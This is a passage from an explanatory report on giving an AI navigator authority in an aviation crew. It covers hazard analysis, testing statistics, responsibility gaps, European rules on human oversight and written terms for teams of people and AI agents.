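The project behind the interviews about an AI infusion pump also compared ways of finding hazards. According to the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, the researchers described four ways of using the pump at different levels of automation and applied three methods of analysis.

The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) breaks a task into steps and examines which errors a person could make at each. For an insulin pump, it might show that a nurse could silence an alarm without checking the dose. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) maps how activities in everyday work affect one another. It could reveal that a late blood test, a trip to the scanner and a change of shift are harmless separately but dangerous together, even if nobody makes an obvious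 mistake. The third method was the SMART approach of NHS Digital, which was then responsible for health service IT in England. An analysis of the technology would cover faults such as the pump receiving another patient's blood sugar reading.

The researchers treated the three methods as complementary. This seems right, because each would find hazards that the others could easily miss. On method, they mainly recommended analysing hazards at the level of the whole clinical system or the patient's path through it. They also advised developers to design for handovers and for variation in how people work, and advised hospitals to consider creating specialist AI jobs.

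The methods identify what could go wrong, but not how often. Nobody can supply those frequencies for an imagined pump. A hospital would have to get them from simulation and supervised use before it could complete a safety case.

Projects on autonomous systems have often focused more on the technology than on the work around it. Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 projects from one British research programme, in fields from farming to space. In their judgement, only one, about an AI system for the Welsh ambulance service, used a method for understanding the whole work setting. That count may be too low, because the infusion-pump project, another of the 22, also studied the clinical system. Still, the reviewers thought many of the other projects would have benefited from such an analysis. One project on fruit-picking robots gave each hazard a severity score, but the reviewers could not tell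 whether it had considered the full system.

York researchers have also published two guides to building safety cases, one for a machine-learning component and the other for an autonomous system in its surroundings. The first would suit the claim about the navigator's competence. The claims about handover and disagreement would need a framework that also covers people, their tasks and their organisation. Preston and colleagues want to add such a framework but had not yet built it in 2025.

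### What laboratory experiments can support

Laboratory experiments are much better at showing that a team can fail in a particular way than at showing that a serious failure is rare. If simulated crews keep missing targets because the AI pilot doesn't volunteer information, a designer has good reason to expect the same problem in real flights.

If a test has *n* independent trials and no failures, the highest failure rate *p* that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, comes from:

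(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n*, this gives a *p* of about 3/*n*. Ten crews with the synthetic pilot flew five missions each. If researchers had looked for fatal errors in those 50 missions and found none, the true rate could still have been about one mission in 17. To support the claim that at most 10 limits in a million are dangerous, the navigator would have to set about 300,000 limits in a row without a dangerous one.

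A computer can simulate 300,000 limits, but it is hard to make the simulated terrain, weather and map errors resemble the real ones. Claims about people need fewer trials, but each trial is more expensive. Showing that pilots take over successfully at least 95 per cent of the time requires 59 surprise handovers without a failure, and the pilots have to be as tired, bored or busy as they would be in service.

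Kargarnovin and colleagues see a shift since 2020 toward applied settings with higher stakes. They base this partly on a map of keywords coloured by average publication year, in which "healthcare" and "trust" are recent. The map shows what researchers have been writing about, but a study about emergency response can still take place on a computer in a university. The review's shares for aviation, emergency response and healthcare therefore don't show how much evidence comes from real flights, fires or patients.

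Some of the studies they reviewed suggest which laboratory results will be hardest to apply in real workplaces. In simulated rescues, participants used the AI's autonomous mode more as they became familiar with it, so a trial in a crew's first week may be a poor guide to how much the pilot will check the AI's work in the sixth month. Other participants overestimated their AI teammates, and even repeated feedback did not fully teach them where the AI was strong or weak. Experience alone may therefore not prepare a pilot to apply the rule on disagreement well. Kargarnovin and colleagues recommend studies that follow teams over time in their workplaces.

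Such studies are difficult in aviation because it has few AI team members to follow. Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective*, held a workshop with 20 people from JARVIS, a European project developing digital assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports. The participants said their systems were not yet team members. They saw several steps between the "clever tool" they were building and a teammate, and one questioned whether a teammate was even wanted in aviation.

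The participants also asked how to test and validate work that people and AI do together, what should happen when a system is wrong or stops working, and who would then be responsible. A safety case has to answer these questions. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues compared these concerns with the National Academies report and found that the report confirmed the need for better ways to evaluate teams. Its discussion of failures focused more on detecting bias and making AI aware of its limits than on what to do after the AI fails.

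The workshop is a weak guide to how important each concern is, because it lasted 25 minutes and a badge went to the group that listed the most challenges. It does show that people who build these systems lack an established method for some of the claims in the table.

An operator could collect some of the missing evidence by letting the navigator calculate limits on ordinary flights while the pilot still sets the real ones, much as EASA wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit systems with two pilots still at work. This would test only competence, so the operator would also need simulator trials of handover and disagreement. It would then need a period in which the navigator has authority only where the aircraft is high enough for the pilot to correct a mistake.

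### Responsibility gaps, many hands and misplaced blame

Even a good safety case leaves some risk, so people need to know who is responsible when the navigator's mistake causes harm. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called one difficulty a "responsibility gap". A machine that learns may do something its maker could not predict and its user could not control. If the navigator sends the aircraft into a hillside for a reason nobody could have foreseen, it seems unfair to blame the maker or the user and pointless to blame the navigator.

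A related difficulty, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of "many hands", can arise without AI. Suppose an aircraft crashes into a new mast. The map supplier had left the mast out, the developer had tested the navigator on old maps, the operator had approved the area without an inspection, and the pilot was watching the fuel. Each contributed to the crash, but none caused it alone. AI adds more contributors, because the navigator may depend on a language model from one company, software from another and data from a third.

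Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, the human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the company that made it. In the photography crew, the pilot would probably be blamed for a crash, as the person in charge of the aircraft. In the infusion-pump interviews, others expected clinicians to take the blame by default.

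Unclear responsibility can cause accidents as well as complicate investigations of them. Preston and colleagues point out that if nobody knows who is responsible for an AI system, nobody may be monitoring its condition, and hazards go unnoticed. If the developer and the operator each assume that the other is checking for outdated maps, the safety case should list this as a hazard.

A fairer approach is to ask in advance who could prevent each kind of failure. For the navigator, the answers might look like this.

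| Failure | Who should mainly answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous limit in tested conditions, without a warning | The developer | It built and tested the software |
| A flight over ground the operator has not mapped | The operator, or the pilot if the pilot chose to go there | They controlled where the aircraft flew |
| A handover three seconds before impact | The developer and the operator | They decided how much warning a pilot would get |
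| A clear warning that the pilot ignored with a minute to spare | The pilot, at least in part | The pilot had the information, the time and the power to act |
| A dangerous limit after an update that nobody tested with a crew | The operator | It should have suspended the role |

The safety case can help protect the pilot. If it is based on the assumption that a pilot needs ten seconds to take over, the operator can't reasonably blame a pilot who had only three. The same document can count against a pilot who had the ten seconds and did nothing. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need a log of when the navigator sent each warning and what the pilot could see at the time.

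### Must an equal member answer for harm?

Some people conclude from these problems that an AI system can't be an equal team member, however good its altitude limits are. They argue that an equal member has to answer for its share of the team's mistakes, and that an AI system can't do this because it has no money, licence or freedom to lose.

The argument succeeds for equality in accountability, but it is a less convincing reason to deny an AI system an equal vote or equal authority. Jurors in England and the United States have one vote each, and nobody can sue or punish them for an honest but mistaken verdict. The legal system handles such mistakes in other ways, including appeals and sometimes state compensation. Members of a group can therefore sometimes have an equal vote without answering personally for the result.

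Jurors are people who understand what a wrong verdict does to somebody, and that may make them careful. Fear of losing a licence can make a pilot careful too. The navigator lacks this motive, but care in setting altitude limits matters because it prevents errors, and testers can measure errors directly. Liability can also motivate the developer to improve the navigator and the operator to restrict its role.

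This supports the reply that others can answer for an AI member, much as a handler answers for a search dog. According to Habli, accountability requires explaining what happened and dealing with the consequences. The navigator can help with the explanation by keeping a log, although its account of its reasons may be wrong. People have to compensate the victims, face their families and make changes.

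The reply works only if those people have enough control. A handler trains the dog, watches it and can call it back. An operator that can't examine the navigator's model and learns about updates only after they happen has much less control over what it is responsible for. It should insist that the developer either give advance notice of updates or accept more of the liability.

The law can separate compensation from blame. In many countries, employers have to pay for harm that employees negligently cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which member states have to put into national law by 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. Under it, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Such rules can get victims compensated even when it is unclear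 whether anyone deserves blame. They don't completely close the gap in moral responsibility, but some accidents involving only people leave the same gap.

Giving the navigator more authority changes what people are responsible for. A pilot who approves each limit is responsible for that approval. If the limits take effect without approval, people are responsible for having given the navigator this role, for how well they tested it, and for whether they acted on warnings in its logs. This shifts some of the burden from the pilot to managers, and the people concerned should explicitly accept the change before the first flight.

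### European rules

European regulators are turning some of these requirements into rules, but most are proposals or don't yet apply.

| Document | What it covers | Status and dates |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposal, published on 10 November 2025 for a three-month consultation |
| Proposed Issue 3 of EASA's concept paper | Guidance on further AI techniques and on "advanced automation" (Level 3) | Draft guidance, published on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August |
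| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Human oversight of high-risk AI systems | In the Act since 2024, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 |

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA's 2025 proposal is meant to prepare for future requirements on AI assistance and human-AI teams. The proposal is the first of two stages. EASA planned to publish a second proposal in 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

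Proposed Issue 3 extends EASA's guidance to Level 3. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and concepts (EASA, 2026).

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) warned that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that regulators find out whether people can realistically do what is expected of them when things go wrong, and who remains responsible under advanced automation. These questions closely match the claims about handover and disagreement.

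EASA also wants the amount of evidence to depend on how much people rely on a system. If an aviation company fully and independently checks the output of an AI tool, the tool may not need formal qualification. If the company relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool should qualify at a level that matches the risk. In the photography crew, a navigator with the final say on altitude would therefore need much stronger evidence than one whose limits the pilot recalculates.

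Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate for the system, these people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. An AI system could therefore have an equal say or vote, and could also have considerable authority if somebody can intervene. A final say that no person could reverse or interrupt would be hard to reconcile with the article.

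The EU has postponed these obligations. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules on high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. An AI infusion pump would probably belong to the second group.

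Article 14 would not apply to the navigator as directly, because the AI Act leaves most of aviation to the sector's own rules. EASA describes its 2025 proposal as a response to the part of the Act that contains Article 14. Until this proposal or a later one becomes binding, an operator can use the 2025 text to see what evidence EASA is likely to want, but not to prove that a role is lawful.

### Written terms for the team

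Regulations and safety cases leave many everyday matters open, such as how the navigator should announce a limit and who reviews its logs. Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, offer 24 guidelines for teams that include agents built on large language models. They drew up 27 guidelines from a workshop with 15 experts and 481 recommendations found in 93 papers, then reduced them to 24 after ten more experts had tried them out on imagined failures.

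The guidelines address the AI agent, the people who work with it, the team's designers and the organisation around them. They are a useful model for written terms because each duty falls to a specific party. The table lists one guideline for each party and adds a possible term for the photography crew.

| Addressed to | Guideline, in brief | Possible term |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent | Communicate plainly and with a view to action | The navigator gives each limit and the reason for it in one sentence |
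| The person | Use prompts to check the agent's output | Before take-off, the pilot asks which limit on the route is least certain |
| The team designer | Make agents modular | The operator can switch off the altitude role and keep the route planning |
| The organisation | Audit the team periodically | Every three months, the operator compares the logs with the error rate in the safety case |

The workshop experts recommended separate guidelines for people and agents because they saw the relationship between them as inherently asymmetric. They also thought that control could shift during the work, even if a person keeps overall control, and that team members need a proper handover when it shifts. Both views are consistent with giving a navigator authority over one kind of decision.

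Yurrita and colleagues changed some guidelines in response to criticism. One had told agents to explain their output so that people could verify it. Experts feared that explanations might make people rely on the agent too much, so the revised guideline refers to "information" instead. They also moved a duty from the user to the team designer because it seemed too demanding for ordinary users, even after training. An operator should check whether its own terms also demand too much of users, since a pilot, for example, can't carry out ten checks during a three-minute approach to a target.

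The evidence for the guidelines is limited. All 25 experts worked at academic institutions, and no real team used the guidelines. The experts found them relevant to agents that help with coding and legal work, but less relevant to travel and personal health assistants, where it was unclear who the team was. None of the scenarios involved an agent with authority over a physical danger.

The guidelines also leave out some of the terms that matter most for an equal role. They include correcting an agent that strays from the team's goals, but none is specifically about whose decision stands in a disagreement, who pays for harm, or what error rate ends the agent's role. An operator would have to take these terms from the safety case and its agreement with the crew. One expert thought a database of failures would be very useful but warned that people tend to write bad documentation, so the operator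 should have the software record failures automatically where possible.
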